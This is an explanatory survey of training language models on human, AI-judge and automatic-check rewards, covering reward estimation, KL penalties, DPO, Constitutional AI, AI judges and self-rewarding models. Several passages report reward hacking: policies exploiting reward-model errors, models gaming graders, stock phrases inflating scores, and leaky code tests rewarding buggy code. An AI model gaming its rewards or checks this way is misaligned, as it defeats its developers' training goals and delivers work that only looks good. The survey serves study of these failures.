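# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from verifiable rewards: replacing the human labels of RLHF

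## How RLHF estimates a reward, and what changes when the labels do not come from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The second model's score is then used as the reward, and the language model is trained to write answers that score highly. Two later methods also train the language model on a reward but get that reward from a different source. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model makes the judgements. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the last number in a maths solution with the known result or by running code against tests.

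*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats RLHF as an estimation problem. The reward is latent, meaning nobody observes it, and people's comparisons are noisy evidence about it. Labels that do not come from people are evidence about a different quantity and have different errors.

A language model takes a text, the prompt $x$, and produces another text, the answer $y$. It writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The product of the tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, people call the distribution $\pi$ a policy, and they use the same word for the model itself. Training changes the model's parameters and so moves probability from some answers to others.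 In the usual RLHF setup, an episode consists of one prompt, one complete answer and one reward.

### The steps of RLHF

The standard RLHF pipeline goes back to InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next token of internet text rather than to follow instructions, and trained it in three steps with the help of about 40 contractors.

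1. Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these comparisons to give any answer a score.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raised the probability of high-scoring answers in small, limited steps.

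Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Researchers can also repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting new comparisons of answers from the newest policy.

RLHF collects comparisons instead of asking people to write more good answers. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that tone or harmlessness rarely has a single correct version to imitate. But a comparison shows only which answer someone preferred, so converting comparisons into a score requires a model of how people choose.

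### From comparisons to a reward

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a reward $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the chance that a person picks the first is 50%. If the first answer's reward is higby 1, the chance is 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The gap can also be estimated from people's choices. If they pick the first answer in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap is about 1.

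Most pairs get only one or a few labels, so the reward model has to combine evidence across similar answers. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, this means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. If the reward were a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, this would be logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

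The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so no number of comparisons can determine their absolute level. Rewards of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 102, and the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Statisticians say that the level of the reward is not identified. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better, and two answers can both be bad even if the gap between their rewards is large.

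Liu and colleagues describe a variant in which each labeller has a reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the reward gap, so careless labellers choose closer to 50-50. If all the labellers are equally reliable, the data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap. A near-even split could then mean that the two answers are almost equally good or that the labellers are careless.

### Optimising against the estimate

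With a reward model in hand, one could simply look for the policy with the highest average score. That tends to go badly when the scores are imperfect, because the policy can move to strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore adds a cost for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

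The first term is the average reward over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the new policy often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. $\tau$ (many papers write $\beta$) sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with a revision dated November 2026, reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty.

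The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and reweights each answer by the exponential of its reward. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 1. At $\tau = 1$ the optimal policy gives B 23% of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$ it gives B more than 99.9% of the time. An answer that the reference policy would never give stays at zero, whatever its reward.

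Errors in the reward pass through the same exponential, so a weaker penalty (smaller $\tau$) amplifies them as much as it amplifies true differences in reward. If the reward model overrates B by half a point, the odds of B rise by a factor of about 1.6 at $\tau = 1$ and about 148 at $\tau = 0.1$.

However, adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because $Z(x)$ absorbs it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and it explains why training does not need the missing level of the reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real model, and PPO can only work towards the optimum by sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the paper's method, rearranges the formula to express the reward as $\tau \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term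 that is the same for both answers in a comparison. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, so DPO fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### Bias, variance and reward hacking

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the average error over many repetitions of the whole data collection. Variance measures how widely the estimates from those repetitions scatter around their own average.

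Collecting more labels reduces the variance of a preference estimate but not its bias. Suppose 60% of a population would prefer answer A to answer B. A poll of 100 random people will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and a poll of 10,000 by about half a point. If a judge that picks A 70% of the time because A is longer replaces the people, 10,000 queries will typically give an estimate within about half a point of 70%, which is 10 points too high.

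A fitted reward model contains both random and systematic errors, but the difference matters little when a policy is trained against it. If chance mistakes in the labels raised the score of some phrasing, that error stays fixed once the model is fitted, and the policy receives too much reward each time it uses the phrasing.

The estimated reward is $\hat r = u + e$, where $u$ is the true quality of an answer and $e$ is the error. Reward hacking means optimising $\hat r$ where $e$ is large and positive, so that $\hat r$ rises without $u$ improving. A small average error gives little protection, because optimisation favours high-scoring answers instead of sampling at random. If 100 equally good answers have scores with independent, normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score will overstate that answer's quality by about 2.5 on average.

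Training also changes which answers the policy gives, while the reward model has learned from the answers of earlier policies. Liu and colleagues stress that good predictions on those answers do not guarantee good predictions on answers that were rare or absent in the data. Ouyang and colleagues found only a small loss when they tested their reward models on new labellers. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of others. That result provides little evidence about how well a reward model will judge the new answers that optimisation produces. Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment that comes closer to testing this. The researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model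 no longer showed up on the other.

The KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near the answers the reward model was trained on. But it depends only on the policy's distance from the reference policy, so the policy can still exploit reward model errors close to the reference policy with little penalty.

### Three sources of reward

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a second person would have reversed the label on more than a quarter of comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in public datasets at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. If these errors were random, detecting a small preference would take roughly twenty times as many comparisons at 39% noise as with clean labels, and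 roughly five hundred times as many at 48%. These estimates are probably too low, because errors tend to cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts.

The results in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) fit these numbers fairly well. Their policies improved clearly with Anthropic's human labels, despite the noise in them. With SHP, they found no meaningful improvement over the fine-tuned baseline after correcting for answer length.

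Some of this disagreement is not noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that people also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous or because their values differ. Removing a few bad labellers would not fix the problem either, because in the ratings of harmful content that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines, inconsistency varies by degree across people, with no separate group of unreliable ones. Collecting more labels will average out slips of attention, but it cannot determine whose preferences the reward should represent. Fitting a single reward to the pooled labels makes that choice implicitly, usually in favour of the majority.

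**AI labels.** RLAIF, which began with Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022, replaces the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that an AI judge does. The two probabilities can be close enough for AI labels to be useful. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, and human evaluators compared each policy's summaries with a baseline's. They preferred the summaries from the policy trained on AI labels 71% of the time and those from the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels.

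AI labels are also cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, and AI data have low noise and high bias. This seems right as a first approximation, but bias depends on what the labels are meant to measure. Human labels have low bias as a measure of what the chosen labellers prefer, which may not be what users prefer. Collecting a hundred times more labels from an AI judge gives a very precise estimate of the judge's preference but doesn't bring that preference any closer to people's.

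*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). It keeps RLHF's KL-regularised objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so there is no latent preference to infer. The reward also has a meaningful zero because a check can fail every answer to a prompt, whereas a comparison only shows which answer is preferred.

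A check for the right number is narrow and does not reward the model for staying polite or safe. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, training on checked answers raised the score on grade-school maths problems from 84.3 to 87.6, while the average over all evaluations rose from 64.4 to 64.8 and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Weakening the KL penalty let the policy move further from its starting point, and average scores usually dropped.

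The signal can also be very rare. A comparison always yields a label, however poor both answers are, but a check yields information only if some of the sampled answers pass and others fail. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters initially solved 0.08% of its maths questions. It was trained with GRPO, which rewards each answer relative to others for the same prompt. At that success rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers would have contained no success and given the model nothing to learn from. With a different prompt format, the success rate was 18.3% and 80% of groups carried some signal. The check was the same in both cases, so how rare the signal is depends on the policy and the task together. The signal can also become rare during training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports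 that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training.

A check is usually easy to run but harder to build well. The developers whom the research group Epoch AI interviewed about training environments said that models learn to game the graders, and that preventing this takes extensive iteration.

| | Human labels (RLHF) | AI labels (RLAIF) | Automatic checks (RLVR) |
|---|---|---|---|
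| Observation | A person's choice between two answers | A judge model's choice between two answers, or its score for one | Pass or fail for one answer |
| Target of the estimate | The reward behind the labellers' choices | People's preference, with the judge's preference in its place | Correctness, as the task defines it |
| Main source of error | Inattention, ambiguity and real disagreement | Biases that run through all of the judge's labels | Wrong verdicts, and qualities outside the check |
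| Effect of more data | Reduces random slips; leaves disagreement about values | Sharpens the estimate of the judge's preference; leaves the bias | Finds more successes; leaves the check's mistakes |
| How often the signal appears | At every comparison | At every comparison | Only when some sampled answers pass and others fail; rare on hard tasks |
| Cost | A dollar or more per label | Under a cent per label | Usually little per check; much more to build tasks and graders |

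### Are checks less noisy?

Liu and colleagues write that the reward in RLVR is "often less noisy" than human feedback, and that the difficulty moves from estimation to exploration, meaning the search for rare successes. The reward is less noisy in the sense that a deterministic program returns the same verdict on the same answer every time, whereas two human labellers may disagree. But if the program is wrong about an answer, it repeats the error every time, so low variance is not evidence of low bias.

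A check can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, observes that work on RLVR often treats the check as exact. It also notes that the error rate depends on the goal. If the designer wants valid reasoning, accepting a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive. Lambert is less concerned, and says that most RLVR setups leave out reward models because models are robust to over-optimisation in maths and code. This is hard to reconcile with what Epoch AI's interviewees report, though they were talking about a wider range of tasks.

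The claim needs testing on the answers that a trained policy produces, since an error rate measured on ordinary answers may not hold there. The effect of errors also depends on whether they follow a pattern. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models errors that depend only on whether an answer is right, and finds that they mainly slow learning as long as the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Errors that recur on answers with a certain property are more dangerous, because a policy can learn to produce such answers. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), these errors could stall training or make it collapse, and the overall error rate poorly predicted which would happen. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined test suites for code that are in real use. Their errors appeared benign on average, but close to half of the reward that leaked through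 the weak tests went to code with real bugs.

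## Getting preference labels from an AI judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback changes one step of RLHF by having a language model, the AI judge, compare pairs of answers in place of a human contractor. The later steps can stay the same. Someone still has to decide what to ask the judge, how to turn its output into a label, and which comparisons to leave to people. Later work followed the approach of two studies from 2022 and 2023. Their results come from models far weaker than current ones, but their designs still help show where the errors come from.

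### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful answers. In earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to sensitive questions, and the assistant had learned to give them. The new method replaced the workers' judgements of harm with 16 written principles, the "constitution". One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

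The method begins with supervised learning:

1. A model that RLHF has trained only for helpfulness answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful output.
2. An instruction based on a randomly drawn principle asks the same model to criticise its answer, for example by pointing out anything dangerous or illegal.
3. A further instruction asks it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 run four times for each prompt, with a new random draw each time.
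4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them out made little difference with large models. The supervised stage mainly prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reweight answers that the reference policy already gives. After this stage, harmless answers that still engage with the question are common enough to reward.

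The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate model, acting as judge, receives the conversation, one of the principles and the two answers as options A and B. The label is the pair of probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as its next token, rescaled to add up to one. Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons to train a single reward model.

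People therefore still supplied about 43% of the comparisons, including every label for helpfulness. They also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt, and 42,496 of the provocative prompts. The helpful model that produced the criticisms was trained with RLHF.

A label in the form of a probability is called a soft label, and it tells the reward model how large a gap to aim for. If the judge gives the first answer a probability $p$ and the reward model puts the gap between the two rewards at $\Delta$, training minimises

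$$-p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

For a single pair, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gap is about 0.4 for a label of 0.6 and about 2.2 for a label of 0.9. A hard label of 1 pushes the gap up without limit, even if the judge was nearly undecided.

Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made large models more accurate but worsened their calibration, because the written reasoning usually named a winner and the probability then moved to nearly 0 or 1. As a crude fix, they clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limited the reward gap implied by any label to about 0.4. Without the clamp, the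 policy learned to give more extreme answers. This is expected because the optimal policy depends exponentially on reward, so overstated reward gaps move the policy further at a fixed KL penalty.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting models in open conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained with AI labels less harmful than those trained with human labels. Some of this gap probably comes from a change in instructions. The workers in this test were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection to one that dodged the question, while the workers who labelled the human training data had picked the less harmful answer, which tended to reward dodging.

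Training for too long also produced an early case of reward hacking against AI labels. The policy became too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. Making the same correction with human labels would have required new instructions for the labelers and another round of data collection.

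### From a prompt to a label

Bai and colleagues had not compared two policies that differed only in the source of their labels. Lee and colleagues did, in the study whose main result on summaries appeared in the previous section. Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023 that had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. In its fullest form, the labelling procedure has four steps:

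1. The prompt gives the judge instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text to summarise and two candidate summaries. It ends by asking for an explanation of which is better.
2. The judge writes its reasons.
3. The researchers add those reasons to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and record the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token.
4. They repeat the procedure with the two summaries in the opposite order and average the results.

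If $P(\text{"1"} \mid y_1, y_2)$ is the probability of the verdict "1" when $y_1$ comes first, the final label for $y_1$ is

$$\hat p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{"1"} \mid y_1, y_2) + P(\text{"2"} \mid y_2, y_1)\big].$$

The judge sees each pair in both orders, and we average the two probabilities, because judges tend to favour a position. The smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, and the largest for 18%. If a judge gives $y_1$ a probability of 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 60%. If a judge always picks whatever comes second, the label is 50%, and the reward model learns nothing from that pair about which answer is better. Averaging thus turns a position error into missing information, which does much less damage than a wrong label. It doesn't correct errors that depend on the answer itself, such as extra credit for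 length, because the judge makes them in both orders.

Better prompts raised the judge's agreement with human labels on summaries slightly, from 76.1% with a basic prompt to 78.0% with detailed instructions and reasoning. Human labellers agree with one another at a similar rate on the same dataset, 73–77% of the time, but the comparison favours the judge because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. Worked examples helped with harmlessness but not with the other tasks, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

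Sampling 16 sets of reasons and averaging the verdicts also made agreement worse, by up to five points. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging over five sets. Averaging reduces the variance of a judge's verdict, so it helps only if variance is a large part of the error. Lee and colleagues suspect that the randomly sampled reasons were worse than the most likely set.

These differences in agreement may matter more than their size suggests. When the researchers trained one policy on labels with 76.1% agreement and another on labels with 78.0%, human raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. This comparison used only one pair of training runs, so the link between agreement and summary quality is far from established.

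Prompting can also partly make up for a judge's small size. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), researchers at Fudan University had the judge first answer the user's question itself, then criticise the candidate answers using its own as a reference, and finally choose between them. With this procedure, a judge with 13 billion parameters gave usable labels under a principle as general as "best for humanity". However, if the judge's own answer is wrong, it may mark down a correct candidate.

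### Scoring answers directly

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. In this variant, direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy is training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities for them:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x),$$

which the researchers then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8, the result is 7.4, so two answers that would both get a 7 can still receive different rewards.

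A reward model trained on the initial policy's answers becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Direct scoring avoids this problem because the judge scores the current policy's answers itself, without a reward model. But the judge may be no more reliable than a reward model on unusual answers, and its mistakes go directly into the reward. It also has to run on every answer during training, which limits how large it can be.

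Scoring answers and comparing them can also produce different preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that, for both human and AI labellers, the ratings of two answers disagreed with the direct ranking of the same answers in 60% of cases. A judge's agreement with people on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that its scores will match theirs.

### AI labels against human labels

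In the head-to-head test, both policies started from the same model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and trained against reward models of that size, one trained on AI labels and the other on the original human labels. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. Three raters ranked the policies' answers in each of about 2,000 cases. Since longer answers tend to win, Lee and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the ratio of the answers' lengths and used it to predict the win rate at equal length.

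The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy named. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
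| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| AI labels from a judge of the policy's size against baseline | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct scores from a judge of the policy's size against baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

On summaries, correcting for length removes more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline but barely changes the gap between AI and human labels. The correction is imperfect because it assumes the regression captured how length affects the raters, but it affects both policies similarly. AI labels therefore did about as well as human ones on these two tasks, although a test of this size could miss a difference of a few points.

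For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately and called 64% of the baseline's answers harmless. The rate was 88% with AI labels and 76% with human labels, and correcting for length slightly widened the gap, to 91% against 78%. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier dataset, collected in a period when labelling tended to reward evasive answers, so this result may reflect a weakness of those labels more than a general advantage of AI judges.

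Researchers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out human comparisons. Reward models trained on human labels did better on this check than those trained on AI labels, but the resulting policies were equally good. On summaries, the human-trained reward model was right 79.3% of the time and the AI-trained one 74.2%. On helpful replies, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. The human-trained model had some advantage in this check, since its training labels came from the same source as the test labels. The check also uses ordinary answers, when the answers that matter are those the policy moves towards during training. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people evaluate the result.

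The small judge's result is encouraging for a similar reason. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. The policy trained on the small judge's labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% for the policy trained on the large judge's labels ($p = 0.07$). A reward model trained on the small judge's labels reached 66.4% accuracy, higher than the accuracy of the labels themselves, though on a different test set. We would expect this if many of the small judge's mistakes were close to random, because a reward model averages over many labels.

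Mixing AI and human labels brought no gain. A policy whose reward model was trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and raters preferred the two policies equally. Pooling treats AI and human labels as measurements of the same thing, so if the judge is biased, the reward model learns something between the judge's preferences and people's. Lee and colleagues suggested other designs, such as training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards, but did not test them.

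### Is the gain just a stronger teacher?

Even if AI labels work as well as human labels, labeling may be a poor use of a strong model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), noticed that developers of open models often trained a model first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4. An improvement in the second step could come from learning by preferences, or just from GPT-4 being a stronger teacher than GPT-3.5.

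To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and compared three ways of training the same base model:

- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts;
- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then applying DPO to GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%;
- imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

They repeated this with base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

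Adding GPT-4's preferences usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 without a preference step matched or beat that result for every base model. When the researchers also used GPT-4's answers for the initial 10%, the preference step added little or nothing. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. In another test with Mistral, DPO on GPT-4's preferences gained 14.4 points and PPO gained at most 3.4. Limited computing power may explain the low PPO figure.

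A toy problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality, suggests why imitating a strong teacher can work better than preference training. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Preference training improves the student, but the comparisons contain hardly any answers as good as the teacher's. Imitation trains the student on those answers directly. A weaker KL penalty would let the student move further towards high rewards, but the reward model's errors would also mislead it more.

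GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and graded the results, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Its grading should favour the policy trained on its preferences, but it may also favour policies that imitate its style, which would help the other side of the comparison. Human raters could have shown which effect was larger, but the study relied on automatic evaluation.

The comparison between AI and human labels still holds despite this objection. Lee and colleagues started both policies from the same model and wanted to test whether AI labels could replace human ones. If the AI labels matched human labels because they came from a stronger model, they would still be a working replacement. A stronger teacher also does not easily explain the direct-scoring result on helpful replies, where the judge and the initial policy were the same model and training still produced a 66% win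 rate over the baseline. When a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one, training on its labels can teach a policy things that training on its own answers cannot.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) gives some further evidence that the judge need not be large. The researchers trained a weak model on a labelled dataset, had it label a larger unlabelled one, and found that the judge's size had little effect on how useful its feedback was. By contrast, Lee and colleagues saw agreement fall steeply when they moved to smaller judges, but their judges had only a prompt to guide them. A judge trained on existing labels has direct evidence of what the labellers prefer, though its success still depends on those labels.

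Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the objection to preference training on human feedback, because people asked to write answers at scale often produce worse ones than they would choose. The remedy, imitating a better teacher, is also unavailable to a developer whose own model is already the strongest.

### When the policy judges itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, dropped the outside judge and let the judge improve along with the policy. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model had written the judgements in those examples itself, but the researchers kept only the ones that agreed with human rankings. Each later round then ran as follows:

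1. A fixed model writes new prompts, and the current policy writes four answers to each.
2. The same policy, with a judging prompt, scores each answer out of 5 three times, and the researchers average the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless they tie.
4. DPO trains the next policy on these pairs.

Over three versions of the model, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Average answer length more than doubled over the same rounds, and Yuan and colleagues did not correct for it. Blind human comparisons showed the same trend, but they covered only 50 instructions and the authors did the rating.

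The model's judging improved much less than its win rate. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% after training on the human-filtered examples, then to 80.4% and 81.7% in the two self-rewarding rounds. Most of this improvement came from the human data, and the second self-rewarding round added less than the first. The model improved little at maths and reasoning, and its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but three versions are too few to show where.

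Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of repeated self-rewarding, for a simplified case in which the reward is the policy's own log-probability, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy, with the current policy as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\tau}.$$

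Each round makes likely answers more likely. If three answers start with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, then at $\tau = 1$ three rounds of exact optimisation change them to about 73%, 25% and 2%. The gains level off as the top answer's probability approaches 100%. The order of the answers never changes, so if the initial favourite is wrong, the policy becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

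With finite data, a single round can fail when the starting policy spreads its probability thinly. Fu and colleagues measure this spread by $\kappa_0$, the average of one over the probability of the policy's most likely answer. In the worst case, the failure rate after one round with $n$ samples is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies considered. $\kappa_0$ can be very large for long answers. For example, if the most likely answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 1 in 38,000. The influence of $\kappa_0$ fades exponentially over repeated rounds.

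"Failure" here means that the policy gives its most likely answer a probability of at most one half. The theorem therefore guarantees that the policy becomes more consistent, which is useful if its most likely answer is usually right. The theorem does not directly cover the method of Yuan and colleagues, where the judging prompt can draw on knowledge that the policy does not use when it generates answers.

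Two papers try to make those judgements more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weak results in maths by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the different reward signals inside one model to agree. Disagreement shows that at least one signal is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because signals from the same parameters can share the same mistake.

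## Measuring how an AI judge differs from people

Researchers usually report a judge's agreement with people as a single percentage, which counts every disagreement equally even though disagreements affect training differently. As with automatic checks, random errors mainly slow learning, but if the judge's errors favour some property of the answers, such as length, the policy learns to produce that property.

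### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose that a judge shares people's preferences but gives the wrong label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers contain. If people prefer $y_1$ with probability $p$, the label favours $y_1$ with probability

$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a 70% preference becomes 62%, and an even split stays even. The majority preference stays the same as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Its distance from 50% is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, so detecting a small preference takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many here. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) derives the same factor for training directly on comparisons, where independent flips multiply the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$ without reducing the variance of each label. Errors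 that fall mostly on near-ties do less harm, because clear comparisons keep almost their full weight.

Reward models tolerate a fair amount of this noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted scored 80.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, close to its accuracy without noise. With entirely random labels, it scored 53%, about the same as guessing.

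Now suppose the judge makes no random errors but adds a bonus $b$ to an answer's reward for every extra 100 words. Its preferences still fit the Bradley-Terry model, with $r + b \times \text{length}/100$ in place of $r$. A sufficiently flexible reward model trained on unlimited labels converges to this biased reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

Even a small bonus can have a large effect after optimisation. When two equally good answers differ by 100 words, a judge with $b = 0.2$ prefers the longer one only 55% of the time. But at a KL weight of $\tau = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, or about 7.4. If the reference policy gave the two answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the longer one 88% of the time. Random flips would have left the two equally likely.

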